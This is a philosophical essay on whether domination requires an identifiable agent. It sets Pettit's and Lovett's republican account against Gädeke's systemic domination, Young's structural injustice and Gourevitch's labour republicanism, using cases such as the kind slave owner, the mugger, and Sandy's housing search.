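# Can a global order dominate when no one is in charge? Structural and agential domination of states and peoples

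## What domination is, and why it may need someone who dominates

Domination, in political philosophy, is subjection to power that the people under it do not control. The word comes from the Latin *dominus*, meaning master, and the Romans used *dominatio* for a master's relation to a slave. Philosophers have since applied the idea to husbands and wives, employers and workers, governments and citizens, and more recently to whole states and peoples. It is usually easy to identify who holds the power, but not always. A country may find that it cannot keep a tax or a labour law because investors, lenders and rival governments would each respond in ways that make the policy too costly, though none of them gave it an order. Philosophers disagree about whether such a country suffers domination or some other kind of wrong. Some hold that domination is always agential, meaning that an identifiable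 person, organised group or state does the dominating. Others think that rules, norms or markets can dominate too. This is generally called structural domination, though writers use the term in rather different ways.

Most of the modern debate comes from republicanism, a tradition that goes back to the Roman republic. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived it in the late twentieth century. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) remarks that writers who draw on this tradition have made domination a "master complaint" in politics. Nearly everyone else in the debate either builds on his theory or attacks it.

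### The kind slave owner

Republicans often begin with the example of a slave whose kind owner gives no orders, never punishes him, and lets him work, travel and marry as he pleases. The slave does what he wants, but only with his owner's permission. Isaiah Berlin's theory equates freedom with the absence of interference by other people, and on that theory it is hard to see what this slave lacks. Berlin compared the options in a free choice to open doors, and all of the slave's doors are open. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, answers that open doors are worth little if a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will.

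Berlin supplied a good part of the argument. Thomas Hobbes had held that an obstacle takes away a person's freedom only if it blocks what the person wants to do. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then, absurdly, set himself free by learning to like prison. He concluded that freedom requires every door to be open, including the doors nobody wants to push. Pettit uses the same reasoning against Berlin. If non-interference were enough, a slave could set himself free by flattering his owner into leaving him alone. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, a critique of Pettit, Simpson (2017) treats as one of the theory's main supports the idea that a person who needs to please the powerful is not free, even if they succeed.

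### From arbitrary power to uncontrolled power

In Pettit's original definition, as restated in Markoc's *A Critique of the Republican Conception of Freedom* (2011), one agent dominates another when (1) it is able to interfere with the other, (2) it can do so arbitrarily, and (3) this ability extends to "certain choices" that are open to the other. Because the definition requires only a capacity, it includes the kind owner, who has the power to interfere but doesn't use it. Interference covers more than force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018, revised 2025) illustrates Pettit's three varieties with a bicycle. Crushing the bicycle removes the option of riding it. Slashing its tyre replaces that option with a worse one, riding after a repair. Persuading its credulous owner that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents the option. Because the definition refers to "certain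 choices", an agent can dominate another in one part of life, such as work, without doing so in the rest.

"Arbitrary" was harder to define. In ordinary English it suggests caprice, but much oppressive power is exercised in a regular way. The political theorist Frank Lovett, Pettit's closest ally in this debate, at first stayed near the ordinary meaning, holding that power was arbitrary unless effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrained it. On this view, a ruling group that wrote down its privileges and let independent judges apply them would reduce domination. Lovett was willing to say that even apartheid might have ceased to be domination, while remaining oppressive, if officials had kept strictly to explicit rules. Many readers found this hard to accept. Pettit had tied arbitrariness to whether the powerful must take account of the interests of those beneath them,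 and he later replaced the word with "uncontrolled".

Lovett and Pettit (2019) give the newer definition in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. A person is free in a choice to the extent that no individual or suitably organised group has an uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in it. The change matters because interference and domination can now each occur without the other. Suppose a woman who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to her drinks cabinet, on the understanding that he will return it only at a day's notice. When he makes her wait, he interferes with her choice, but on her terms. If he kept the key out of spite, or for her own good, he would dominate her. Republicans treat taxes and criminal law in the same way. They hold that a state constantly interferes with its citizens, and avoids dominating them only if they control what it does.

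Republicans still disagree about who must control B. Some insist that A must do it, directly or indirectly, while others allow that A's allies or a well-designed constitution can do it for her. Lovett's recent work gives some weight to almost any public constraint on B. Domination also comes in degrees. In Pettit's 2024 version, it varies with how easily and safely B could interfere, how heavy a penalty B could attach to an option, and whether B's advantage is lasting or just momentary luck.

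### Robustness

Republicans do agree that A's protection must be robust, which means that it must hold whatever A wants and, more importantly, whatever B wants. Neither the owner's kindness nor his conscience meets this requirement. Pettit argues that a man who sincerely believes interference is wrong may still interfere out of weakness or malice, so the slave remains exposed to his will. Pettit therefore requires an external check, though he oddly also accepts an internal one if it is as disabling as a phobia.

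Critics have read this as indifference to probability, which Lovett and Pettit deny. To see why, let *p* be the chance that the owner turns hostile, and *q* the chance that, once hostile, he would succeed in interfering. The slave's overall risk is *p* × *q*. Kindness lowers *p*, while enforceable law, personal savings and neighbours who would object all lower *q*. A republican wants to lower *q* even when *p* is already tiny. Because no law brings *q* to zero, Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for how much protection is enough. Protection is sufficient when people can look one another in the eye without any reason for fear or deference that stems from someone's power to interfere.

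A very strong man could overpower his neighbours, and a nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. Even if neither ever considers doing so, the robustness requirement rules out any appeal to their good character. Pettit accepts that in a state of nature loving parents dominate their children just as unloving ones do. Where the law punishes abuse, the case for calling this domination is weaker, because abuse then carries a risk. Perhaps that is the right result, but it shows how quickly a definition based on what people *could* do starts to imply that domination is everywhere.

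### A complaint against someone

In all these cases B is a person or an organisation, and Pettit and Lovett think B has to be one or the other. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) restricts domination to relations between agents, individual or corporate, and Lovett writes that "to be dominated is to have a master".

One reason for the restriction is that a complaint of domination is a complaint against other people. A drought can ruin a farmer as thoroughly as a landlord can, but it makes no sense to resent the drought or demand that it justify itself. This is a good reason to exclude the weather but a weaker one to exclude markets and customs, since people make those and could make them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that the contrast with weather shows that domination is social but leaves open whether it needs a particular dominator.

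Pettit's deeper reason for limiting domination to agents is that he thinks a slave is wronged by having a master, whose will is in charge of the slave's choices. A drought or a price has no will. He still thinks impersonal obstacles matter. Someone too ill or too poor to travel lacks the capacity to travel, and so is not yet even a candidate for freedom in that choice. A just state has to deal with this as well, partly because illness and poverty leave people easy to dominate. Limiting domination to agents therefore mainly affects what to call the hardship and whom to hold to account for it.

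Pettit also considers the rival view that any impersonal force that constrains people is objectionable unless they have taken control of it. He finds this quite implausible in social life. It would imply, he says, that people ought to regulate unplanned shifts in their language, as the Académie Française does. The example suits his purpose because hardly anyone loses much when a word changes its meaning. It is less persuasive against someone who complains of losing a livelihood, because that person has an obvious interest in having some control. Pettit could reply that such a person suffers a different kind of injustice, and much of the later argument depends on whether that reply is enough.

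### The professor and the students

The most technical reason to be strict about who counts as a dominator is that, without limits, everyone is always dominated. The political scientist Keith Dowding called this the coalition problem. For any person at any time, some group of other people could stop her from doing what she wants if they joined forces. Under the robustness requirement, it doesn't matter that they are unlikely to do so. Even kings and generals would be dominated, and a condition that nobody could escape would hardly be an injustice. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination".

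The students in a lecture hall could force their professor out of the room if they all chose to. Christian List and Pettit argued in 2011 that the students still do not dominate her, because they are not a group agent. A group agent is a set of people, such as a company or a state, organised to form fairly consistent judgments and purposes and to coordinate its members in acting on them. The students may each privately loathe the professor without being organised in this way. The answer changes if they have agreed to drive her off campus after one more surprise quiz.

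Simpson found a gap in this answer. Republicans say that citizens must control their state, by mass resistance if necessary. But citizens are not a group agent either, because they quarrel and nobody speaks for all of them. So republicans must already believe that loosely connected people can have powers together. Simpson calls such people a team. He gives the example of a crowd of holidaymakers who see a swimmer in trouble and form a human chain. Before they form the chain, no individual can save the swimmer, but it would be false to say that the crowd together can't.

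If unformed teams have real powers, the coalition problem returns. Simpson imagines a slave with three benevolent owners, any two of whom could overpower him together. He argues that the slave is as unfree as he would be under one kind owner, since he still depends on their permission and has reason to flatter them. A more realistic case is a Dalit man (from the castes once called untouchable) who draws water from a well that higher castes use in a rural Indian village. Suppose every villager has sincerely given up caste prejudice. Only their convictions now prevent an attack, and robustness does not count convictions as protection. This leads to Simpson's dilemma. If people can act together without prior organisation, they dominate each individual among them. If they can't, they have no hold over the state, and the state dominates them all.

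Lovett and Pettit reply that a team needs shared knowledge and a plan before it can act. In their example, a woman jogs the same route through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her successfully together, but none could do it alone. Even if two of them want to, they argue, the pair lacks the ability until each knows that the other wants it, each knows that the other knows, and both can see a plan for doing it, such as a time and a place. In a reasonably healthy society, even sounding out a neighbour about this would be dangerous, so the jogger has no need to ingratiate herself with every pair of neighbours who might attack her.

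Some teams have met these conditions in advance. Lovett and Pettit give the example of a Black customer who enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if any one of them orders him out, the rest will accept it and, if necessary, help. They have planned nothing and may never act, but they dominate him because they could order him out whenever they wished. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a capable team. Lovett later calls it a latent team, meaning people who have already solved, or are about to solve, the problem of coordinating. The students in the lecture hall are not a latent team, since none of them can count on support if he rises and charges the lectern. Citizens of a working democracy are a latent team for resisting an abusive government, because they can expect backing if they do, but not for turning on a random neighbour.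 Lovett and Pettit use this distinction to answer the dilemma.

The reply seems right about the jogger and the café, but less convincing about the three kind owners, who could easily agree on a plan. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave might have good reason to fear them, but insist that he is not yet dominated, because he fears an ability the owners may acquire, not one they already have. But when the slave had one owner, his having a reason to flatter was supposed to show that he was unfree, and it is odd that it should no longer show this when he has three.

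Consumers who together push down a price are a diffuse collective, whose members behave alike but, unlike those in a boycott, have no joint purpose. Lovett and Pettit class them as a mere multitude. It follows from their definition that these consumers cannot dominate a producer, even though they may bankrupt him.

### What social structures add

The café customers can rely on one another only because of the racial norms around them, while the students can't rely on one another, partly because of the respect given to professors. The theory has therefore always included social structure, and the disagreement is over its role. Three claims are easy to confuse here, and nineteenth-century marriage in Britain and America helps to distinguish them.

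Lovett and Pettit claim that structures help agents to dominate. For example, marriage law gave husbands wide discretion to use force, and employers who by custom would not hire women made it hard for them to live without a husband. Lovett and Pettit say that those employers share the moral responsibility, but that the husband is the dominator and the structure dominates only "in a derived sense". Pettit uses the phrase "structural domination" to mean only arrangements that more or less guarantee that some agents will dominate others. Rafeeq Hasan, who rejects this position, named it the facilitation view.

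Another view is that the husband's power counts as domination because of law and custom. On the facilitation view, a husband and a bandit with a gun have different means, but each dominates if he can interfere unchecked. Dorothea Gädeke denies that this is enough. She thinks power over another person amounts to domination only against a background of norms that rank people unequally. Her view still allows for a dominator in every case, but makes his being one depend on those norms.

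The boldest claim is that a structure can dominate by itself. A woman who never marries and avoids every man who might gain a hold over her still lives under laws and customs that restrict what she may do and over which she has no say. Pettit can account for the laws by saying that a state in which she has no vote dominates her. The customs are harder to account for, because no agent issues them. Either she has escaped domination by those customs, or they dominate her without any agent doing so.

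The three claims often lead to the same practical recommendations. Pettit agrees that the way to rescue people from dominating husbands or employers will often be to change the structure that gives those husbands and employers their power. The choice between the claims matters most when a structure constrains people but no one can be identified as the dominator. A defender of the facilitation view may then call the result a structural injustice, meaning a wrong that many people produce while acting within accepted rules, rather than domination.

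### States and peoples

Pettit extends his theory to world politics by treating a people as something that can itself be dominated. A people is the body of individuals whom a state rules and for whom it claims to speak. It is free internally if its members control that state. But the state is a group agent, so outsiders can also have uncontrolled power over it. Pettit lists stronger states, multinational corporations, terrorist networks, transnational churches and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. A corporation might let a government know that it will move abroad unless taxes fall. Pettit thinks this matters for the citizens' sake rather than the state's, because a state that answers to outsiders is to that extent not under its citizens' control and gives those outsiders power over their lives. His remedy is an international order that secures for every people a set of "sovereign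 liberties", choices that all peoples can exercise together, which excludes invading a neighbour or emptying a shared fishery. The eyeball test becomes a straight-talk test, under which representatives of different countries should be able to deal with one another without anyone adopting the tone of a supplicant or a master. Pettit assumes throughout that the world will remain divided into states.

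In *The Domination of States* (2016), which responds to Pettit, Gädeke calls the domination of states as corporate agents "international" and uses "transnational" only for the domination of individuals across borders. Both kinds can fit Pettit's scheme, since each can involve an agent who dominates. In *Domination and Global Political Justice*, Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore (2015) write that domination across borders need not result from any single agent, individual or collective, and can arise from the overlapping and possibly unintended effects of many agents' actions. Domination of that kind does not fit Pettit's scheme. Pettit's corporation that threatens to leave is a dominator by his definition. If a hundred firms leave separately, without a threat or a shared plan, the government may be just as constrained, but no one dominates it by his definition.

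## The mugger in the park: how social rules make one person's power

Suppose a man with a gun stops a woman walking through a park at dusk and demands her valuables. For that moment, he seems to have as much power over her as a slave owner has over a slave. She can act only if he lets her, and even handing over her purse doesn't guarantee that he won't shoot. Pettit and Frank Lovett both count this as domination. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, argues that we can't tell whether it is without knowing what kind of society the park is in. Her argument is also relevant to the government constrained by a hundred firms that each leave separately, because she describes a form of domination in which nobody is the dominator.

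### The dilemma

Slavery and marriage last for years, and it is clear who is under whose power. With the mugger, it is hard to say when his domination begins or whom it covers. If he dominates only the person he aims at, domination is no different from interference, because pointing a gun at someone is already interference. But the example of the kind slave owner was supposed to show that domination doesn't depend on what the powerful person does. If the mugger instead dominates everyone he could shoot, that is consistent with the example, but it means that a man lying on the grass who hasn't noticed him is dominated, like the slave.

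Pettit limits the broader answer with two conditions. The capacity to interfere must be ready for use, so a man who left his gun at home does not yet dominate anyone. The person who has the capacity must also be aware of it, so a mugger does not dominate a visitor at the far end of the park whom he hasn't seen. Gädeke replies that these conditions only reduce the number of people the mugger dominates, and that he dominates the man on the grass once he has glanced at him. Some of Pettit's critics have gone back to the narrower answer. Marilyn Friedman, for example, proposed to define domination as actual or attempted arbitrary interference, which discards what was new in the republican idea.

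The dilemma seems less severe than Gädeke makes it. Domination comes in degrees, so Pettit can say that the mugger dominates the man on the grass slightly and for a few minutes, while an owner dominates his slave almost completely and for life. That view isn't absurd, but it treats the difference as one of degree, and Gädeke has a good case that it is one of kind.

### Opportunity and position

Gädeke returns to slavery and marriage to explain where one person's power over another comes from. A slave may be stronger and cleverer than his owner, but the owner still has power over him because the law treats the slave as property and other people enforce that law. A husband's physical strength gives him lasting power over his wife only where nobody effectively punishes him for using it against her.

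The rules need not be laws. Gädeke imagines a society that forbids rape but regards sexual harassment as flirting. Men there treat a woman's refusal as part of the flirtation, and if she presses charges, people tell her that she provoked the man by refusing. A man who attacks a woman in this society will get away with it even if he is weak, she has learned self-defence, or someone calls the police. Gädeke calls his capacity to interfere *robust* because it survives all these changes. (Pettit uses the same word for protection that holds whatever the powerful want.) In a society of equals, a rapist may also find a woman alone and overpower her, but his capacity is *opportunistic* because anyone who turns up will stop him, and he will face punishment. For Gädeke, only a robust capacity can amount to domination, but not every robust capacity does. A judge's power also comes from social rules,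 but it is not domination if it is under effective control.

Domination therefore almost always involves more than two people. The man in the sexist society relies on police officers who don't investigate and on acquaintances who call the attack a misunderstanding. Gädeke calls them "peripheral agents", a term from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg. They do not dominate the woman themselves, since they have no robust capacity to interfere with her, and some of them are women. But without them the man would have only an opportunity to interfere with her. Gädeke thinks domination without such people could exist, at most, on an island with two inhabitants. The norms can be very local. A school bully may dominate children who like *Star Wars* if the staff and the other pupils accept that such children can be bullied.

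In a sexist society that tolerates or even encourages the mugging of women, the mugger dominates the woman he aims at and every other woman he has noticed. He does not dominate the men, although he could overpower them too, because he would be punished for attacking them. In an equal society, where he is an ordinary criminal whom the police haven't caught yet, he dominates nobody, though he is just as dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South robs an elderly slaver. For a few minutes he could beat the slaver to death, yet it would be strange to conclude that the slaver is now the one being dominated.

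Cases of this kind don't persuade Pettit, who insists, against Gädeke, that people with little power in general can still dominate someone when an opportunity arises, as a mugger does. He could add that he has always paid attention to social context, since he describes dominators as able to interfere "at little cost", and that cost depends partly on how other people will react.

Gädeke replies by asking why, in that case, a can of pepper spray would not be enough. If all that matters is how much the mugger would lose by interfering, a woman who can hurt him should be as free as one whom the law and her neighbours protect. Republicans reject this because they want institutions that give people equal standing, which a private balance of threats doesn't do. A woman with a gun in the sexist society may deter one mugger, but everyone else will still see her as a natural target. Gädeke adds that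 no institution can make crime impossible. If every crime were domination, a republic could at most make interference unlikely, and republicans have always said they want more than that. She also points out that someone who looked only at the two people in the park would describe a white man mugging a black woman and a black woman mugging a white man in the same terms, even in a racist and sexist society.

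These arguments show that power with social backing needs a different remedy from power that depends on luck, but not that the second kind is never domination. Suppose a man in a fairly equal society kidnaps a stranger and keeps her in a soundproof cellar for eight years. No norm permits this, and his neighbours would free her at once if they knew. She depends on his will as completely as any slave. Gädeke treats a long kidnapping as a limiting case, and says we need to ask why nobody noticed or why the police failed to respond. Sometimes the answer will reveal something about the society, but sometimes the kidnapper was just careful.

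Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, makes a similar objection to Henry Richardson and James Bohman, who hold that only recognised institutions can give someone dominating power. People smugglers hold migrants in debt bondage, and the law against it does not make those migrants any freer. Gädeke can explain many such cases because she counts informal norms as well as laws, but she cannot explain a captor who relies on secrecy alone. It seems better to accept Pettit's view that such a captor dominates his captive, and to use Gädeke's account to explain the forms of domination that last for generations.

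### The woman who avoids men

If a woman in the sexist society hides behind a tree before the mugger sees her, he doesn't dominate her. Gädeke then imagines a woman who arranges her whole life this way. She works at a helpdesk for women, lives in a women's housing project and has no relationship with any man who could interfere with her. She still sees advertisements that use women's bodies to sell cars and films that celebrate submissive women, and men still comment on her looks on the street. Other people decide what her sexuality means, and she has no say. Gädeke calls this systemic domination. Norms and practices systematically disempower the woman, even though no particular person dominates her. For the woman in the park, this domination began before she arrived and will continue after she leaves.

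Living under norms one did not choose is not enough to make someone systemically dominated. When Pettit pressed Gädeke on his example of language, she answered that a language constrains its speakers, but all of them can normally help to change it, and it does not usually empower some by disempowering others. The men in the park did not choose the sexist norms either, but they do not suffer systemic domination, because the norms favour them. The women do, because they lack the standing of what Gädeke calls a normative authority, someone with a say in what the rules are and how to interpret them.

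Systemic domination, in Gädeke's sense, still involves people. She denies that the system has any power over and above those who act within it. The woman depends on the "impersonal, accumulated will" of everyone who reproduces the norms in daily life. These people may mean well. The political theorist Sharon Krause recalls that her mother told her to take smaller, more ladylike steps. Frank Lovett has considered whether to describe such people as a large set of masters who each hold a little of the power. Gädeke rejects this description because most of them have no capacity to interfere with this particular woman. She thinks none of them is a dominator, but she still calls them "agents of domination" because together they keep up a relationship that denies the woman equal status.

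### Does the structure only help?

Pettit, by contrast, thinks the same woman is at risk of domination but not yet dominated, as Gädeke reports his view, because no husband or employer has power over her. More generally, he held in *Domination and Subordination* that if it is possible *for* some existing agent to interfere with a person at will, that agent dominates her. If it is merely possible *that* such an agent will appear, she is in danger of domination, and Pettit thinks she should worry about it only as much as its probability warrants.

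The awkward consequence is that the woman has avoided domination by giving up ordinary jobs, mixed company and any prospect of marrying a man. Republicans deny that a slave can free himself by flattering his owner, so it is odd to say that she has escaped by organising her whole life around staying out of reach. Pettit's answer is that a free person has secure protection in the basic liberties, such as working, moving and associating with others, equally with other citizens. The woman clearly lacks this, since she could not take most jobs without acquiring a master. The answer seems right, but it means that the way a society is organised can leave someone less than free before any dominator appears. The language of risk also fits badly with the advertisements and the remarks in the street, which are already happening.

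He could also use the idea of a latent team. If any man who harasses the woman can count on the bystanders to back him up, the street is like the segregated café, and a group dominates her whenever she goes out. This would cover much of what Gädeke has in mind, but not the film-makers and advertisers, who have no common goal and are not waiting to support one another.

The talk of risk rests on the facilitation view, which Lovett defends with a story about an island where slavery is legal. One night the owners realise that slavery is wrong and sail away for good. The law remains on the books, but Lovett says that nobody dominates the slaves any more, because nobody is left who could interfere with them. That seems correct, and it shows that a statute cannot dominate anyone by itself. It is a weaker objection to Gädeke, because the people who upheld the rule have also left. If only the owners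 left, and the magistrates and shopkeepers still refused to hear the former slaves' testimony or trade with them, it would be much harder to believe that the domination had ended.

Blunt introduced a distinction between the *source* of dominating power and its *site*. The source can be personal, like the mugger's gun, or social, like the law of slavery. The site is where the uncontrolled power operates, which can be the dealings between two agents or the rules that fix their positions. In these terms, defenders of the facilitation view hold that institutions are sources of domination but never sites of it, while Blunt thinks they can be both.

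To show this, Blunt gives the gunman an accomplice. The gunman announces that he will not shoot anyone who pays, and the accomplice will hit him with a rubber cosh if he breaks his word. The victim now faces a public rule that a third party enforces, which is all that Lovett's original definition required for power not to be arbitrary. Yet she still has no control over what is happening to her. Blunt sees the same pattern in a state that has an official church and bars members of other sects from the best universities. An admissions officer who turns away a dissenter applies the rule correctly and may have nothing against him. The officer does not dominate him, but the rule limits his choices and he has no way to challenge it.

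These cases count strongly against the view that reliable rules are enough to prevent domination, but less strongly against the facilitation view. Blunt calls them "systemic" domination, but he uses the term differently from Gädeke, assigning the power to whoever used their unchecked position to make the rules. Pettit can agree that lawmakers dominate people through law. The exception is a thought experiment that Blunt himself calls fanciful, in which a legislator imposes apartheid and promptly dies, and machines that nobody can reprogram enforce the laws from then on. The machines have no will, and the privileged group cannot change the rules any more than the others can. Blunt suggests that this might be domination by a system alone, though in 2015 he thought the possibility too remote to be pressing. Gädeke may not be able to agree, because in her account people keep the disempowering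 norms going, a role that machines have taken over here.

Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, goes further than either of them. He calls Pettit's conception "dyadic" because it involves a relation between two parties, and argues that institutions dominate, as the institution of slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that individuals as such never dominate. This lets him directly describe the domination of people whom nobody owns but who live where someone may enslave them at any time. But it makes a slave's complaint against her own master harder to explain. The master could free her tomorrow and chooses not to, and that seems to be part of her domination, whatever the institution contributes. Gädeke can say that the institution gives the master his power and that he dominates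 her by holding it, so these cases do not seem to require Hasan's stronger claim.

### Control or inferiority

Niko Kolodny has questioned whether any of this is about domination. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that republicans conflate two complaints, one about invasion by other people and another about standing beneath them in a social hierarchy. He thinks the second explains most of what is wrong with slavery and caste. In his view, "tempering factors" can make an inequality of power acceptable, for instance if it is brief, easy to escape or limited to a narrow setting, like a flight attendant's authority over passengers. He also revives the coalition problem, arguing that republicans must find domination everywhere.

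Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, defends Gädeke against this charge. If only robust power counts as domination, then the mere fact that others could interfere with someone, alone or together, does not. Icardi also argues that Gädeke can explain a case that Kolodny can't. Kolodny writes that one person cannot have greater power over another if the two never interact. But an unemployed person who answers to no employer still occupies a low place in society, and Icardi thinks this person has a complaint about it even without being able to name a particular superior.

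Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, replies that Gädeke avoids his objections because she has changed the subject from domination to hierarchy. He argues that her account leaves out exposure to another person's power when it doesn't reflect a difference in status, and includes differences in status that don't expose anyone to another's power. He imagines a place where drivers often pick up white hitchhikers and never pick up black ones. A driver who passes someone by does not interfere with him, yet white people there can do something that black people can't. Kolodny calls this greater power *in comparison with* someone, as opposed to power *over* them, and he suspects that systemic domination is just this. He also asks who the dominator is. Gädeke herself says that the peripheral agents do not dominate the woman, and many of the men whom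 the norms favour have no power to affect her. Kolodny suggests that these men may be a "dominant" group but not a dominating one.

He is right on that last point, and Gädeke cannot identify anyone as the dominator. It doesn't follow that only rank is at stake. The hitchhiker mainly lacks a lift, whereas the woman in the sexist society has no say over what her refusal means, which is close to the lack of control that republicans have always complained about. Still, Gädeke does not think that lack of control is enough, since no individual man controls the norms either. She counts people as victims of systemic domination only if the norms also place them below others, so her account depends heavily on rank, as Kolodny suspects. It is unclear whether his own category explains the woman's complaint any better. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, a review of Kolodny's book,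 asks whether the book adequately explains why hierarchies are objectionable in themselves.

Pettit, without relying on Gädeke, answers Kolodny that a slave's main complaint is surely that his master has power over him, and that his low rank follows once everybody knows about that power. His example is Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. As he reads Kolodny, one person subordinates another only if the stronger party uses or welcomes his power, or the weaker party submits to it. Torvald could then solve Nora's problem by being entirely well disposed towards her, although the law would still give him as much power as before. This is a good objection to any theory that makes subordination depend on attitudes, but it is less clear that Kolodny's theory always does. Kolodny also objects to a state that announces harsher penalties for assaulting white people than for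 assaulting black people, even if both groups are equally safe as a result, and that insult does not seem to depend on how anyone responds to it.

Pettit concludes that domination and subordination are two different complaints, and that slavery is wrong in so many ways that it can illustrate either. This seems the most sensible position. Talking about inferiority instead of domination would not make the mugger's case easier to settle. Adam Lovett argues in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion* (2024) that mugging someone is wrong precisely because it subordinates the victim, whereas Gädeke thinks that a robbery in an equal society leaves the victim's standing intact.

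In the same paper Pettit concedes that there can be an injustice with no offender, as when a new technology makes people's hard-earned skills worthless. Those people can then complain to the state, which may have done nothing wrong until then but can put things right. He could likewise say that the woman who avoids men has a claim on her state to change the conditions she lives in, even though nobody dominates her. This is a reasonable answer for someone who lives under a capable government, but a country whose position depends on the habits of many other governments and firms has no state above it to complain to.

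## The tenant who finds no home and the worker who must find an employer

Even under a capable government, people can suffer an injustice without being able to name anyone who did it to them. In her lecture *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), the American political theorist Iris Marion Young gives the example of Sandy, a single mother of two. A developer has bought the run-down city building where Sandy rents and plans to turn it into condominiums, so she has to leave. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for a flat closer to work. A letting agent goes out of his way to help her, but most homes near the mall are single-family houses, and the few flats there are very expensive. Most of the suburban flats she could afford are on the far side of the city, so she puts her savings into a down payment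 on a car. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from work, where she will sleep in the living room. The landlord, like most landlords there, wants three months' rent as a deposit. She has spent that money on the car, so she may become homeless.

Young argues that Sandy is a victim of injustice even though nobody in the story cheats her or treats her with contempt. Sandy has a steady job and hasn't done anything foolish. Her trouble isn't sheer bad luck either, because a shortage of decent cheap housing is predictable in a prosperous city without large-scale non-profit building. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), a retelling on the Blog of the APA, adds that Sandy's society is affluent and that other people benefit from the practices that put her in this position.

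Young argues against blaming the landlord who sold the building. She says that neither law nor custom requires landlords to rehouse their tenants, and that requiring it would give landlords even more influence over who lives where. Her first reason is weak, since people can behave badly while doing only what custom allows. But if this landlord had refused to sell, the city would still have been short of cheap flats.

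Young calls Sandy's situation a structural injustice because it results from the ordinary, rule-abiding actions of many people. She uses "structure" to mean laws, market rules and habits, as well as the roads and railway lines that planners laid down long ago. A structure lasts only as long as people keep acting in certain ways, so she warns against picturing it as something that exists apart from them. Sandy helps sustain it too. She wants to live in the suburbs partly because other people think suburbs are more comfortable. When enough people act on that belief, the suburbs get better schools and shops, their rents rise, and some city neighbourhoods decline. Young accepts that some people in the housing market deserve blame, such as bankers who refuse to lend in certain districts, but punishing all of them would still leave too few affordable flats. She therefore proposes a kind of responsibility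 that participants share without being at fault.

### Having too little and having no say

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young had separately defined domination as institutional conditions that keep people from helping to decide what they do or the conditions in which they do it. Her essay *Five Faces of Oppression* (reprinted in 2014) treats domination and oppression as the two main forms of injustice. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she adds that people live within structures of domination if others can determine the conditions of their actions "without reciprocation", either directly or through the "structural consequences" of what those others do.

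Both definitions mention structure, but structural injustice covers any serious harm that arises in this way, including a lack of housing, while domination in Young's sense is about who gets to decide. Young also separates the two in her 2003 lecture, where she says we should judge institutions both by whether they increase the threat of domination and by whether they give everyone the chance to develop and use their abilities. An engineer on a high salary whose managers decide everything about her work has plenty of opportunities but no say. A city could give every resident, including Sandy, an equal voice in planning and still leave her homeless because a run of bad decisions meant it built far too little.

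Young's definition is broader than Pettit's because it requires only that some people's actions add up to conditions that others must live with and can't influence. No one needs to have the power to interfere in a particular choice. Her definition still refers to other people, though, so it falls short of the claim that a structure can dominate by itself.

Whether Sandy fits the definition depends on which part of her story we consider. Suppose the suburb around the mall has a zoning board that permits only single-family houses, and only residents can vote for its members. The board and its voters then set conditions for Sandy, who has no vote because she can't afford to live there. Pettit could accept this as domination too, since a board is a group agent. By contrast, none of the young professionals who want to live downtown decides anything about Sandy's options. Their demand encourages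 developers to convert old buildings, but most of them are struggling with high prices themselves. Young says that even powerful people, such as the owners of apartment complexes, act under structural constraints. It is hard to say that people with so little control over their own conditions determine Sandy's "without reciprocation."

### Free to leave any employer

American workers in the nineteenth century complained of a related condition, which they called slavery. *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth* (Gourevitch 2015) tells their story through the Knights of Labor. A few Philadelphia garment workers founded the Knights in 1869, and it became the largest workers' organisation in the country. The Knights organised black and white workers together. In 1887 they led a strike of mostly black sugar workers around Thibodaux, Louisiana, some of whom worked for their former owners.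 Planters paid 50 cents a day in pasteboard tickets that workers could spend only at overpriced plantation stores. The state militia broke the strike, and white vigilantes then spent three days killing strikers and their families. Officials never made a credible count of the dead.

The strikers wanted higher wages, paid in real money, but the Knights also hoped to lease a plantation that the workers would run themselves. Across the country, the Knights set up about 500 producers' cooperatives. They wanted to abolish wage labour because, in the words of George McNeill, one of their leaders, there was an "inevitable and irresistible conflict" between the wage system and republican government. In 1882 their journal reprinted a passage from the seventeenth-century republican Algernon Sidney: "he is a slave who serves the gentlest man in the world". This applies the argument about the kind slave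 owner to factories, where good wages and a pleasant foreman don't show that a worker is free.

Unlike slaves, wage workers can resign. The labour republicans, as Gourevitch calls them, answered that workers could leave any particular employer but still had to work for one. Gourevitch finds three stages in their argument. Before there is any contract, workers who own no land or tools must look for someone to hire them. When they make the contract, they are in no position to refuse, so they "assent but they do not consent". Once at work, they must follow orders, which Gourevitch calls personal domination. He uses "structural domination" for workers' dependence on having some employer, which comes from the way property is distributed.

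Pettit and Lovett draw nearly the opposite conclusion about labour markets. If many employers compete and changing jobs is easy, no employer can impose much on anyone, because the worker will go elsewhere. The political theorist Robert Taylor would strengthen this protection with antitrust law and a grant of capital to every citizen. Pettit has also argued for a basic income, an unconditional payment that would let people leave a bad job without another to go to. In an earlier article, *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work* (2013), Gourevitch objects that this helps people escape work but does not change who controls workplaces and productive property.

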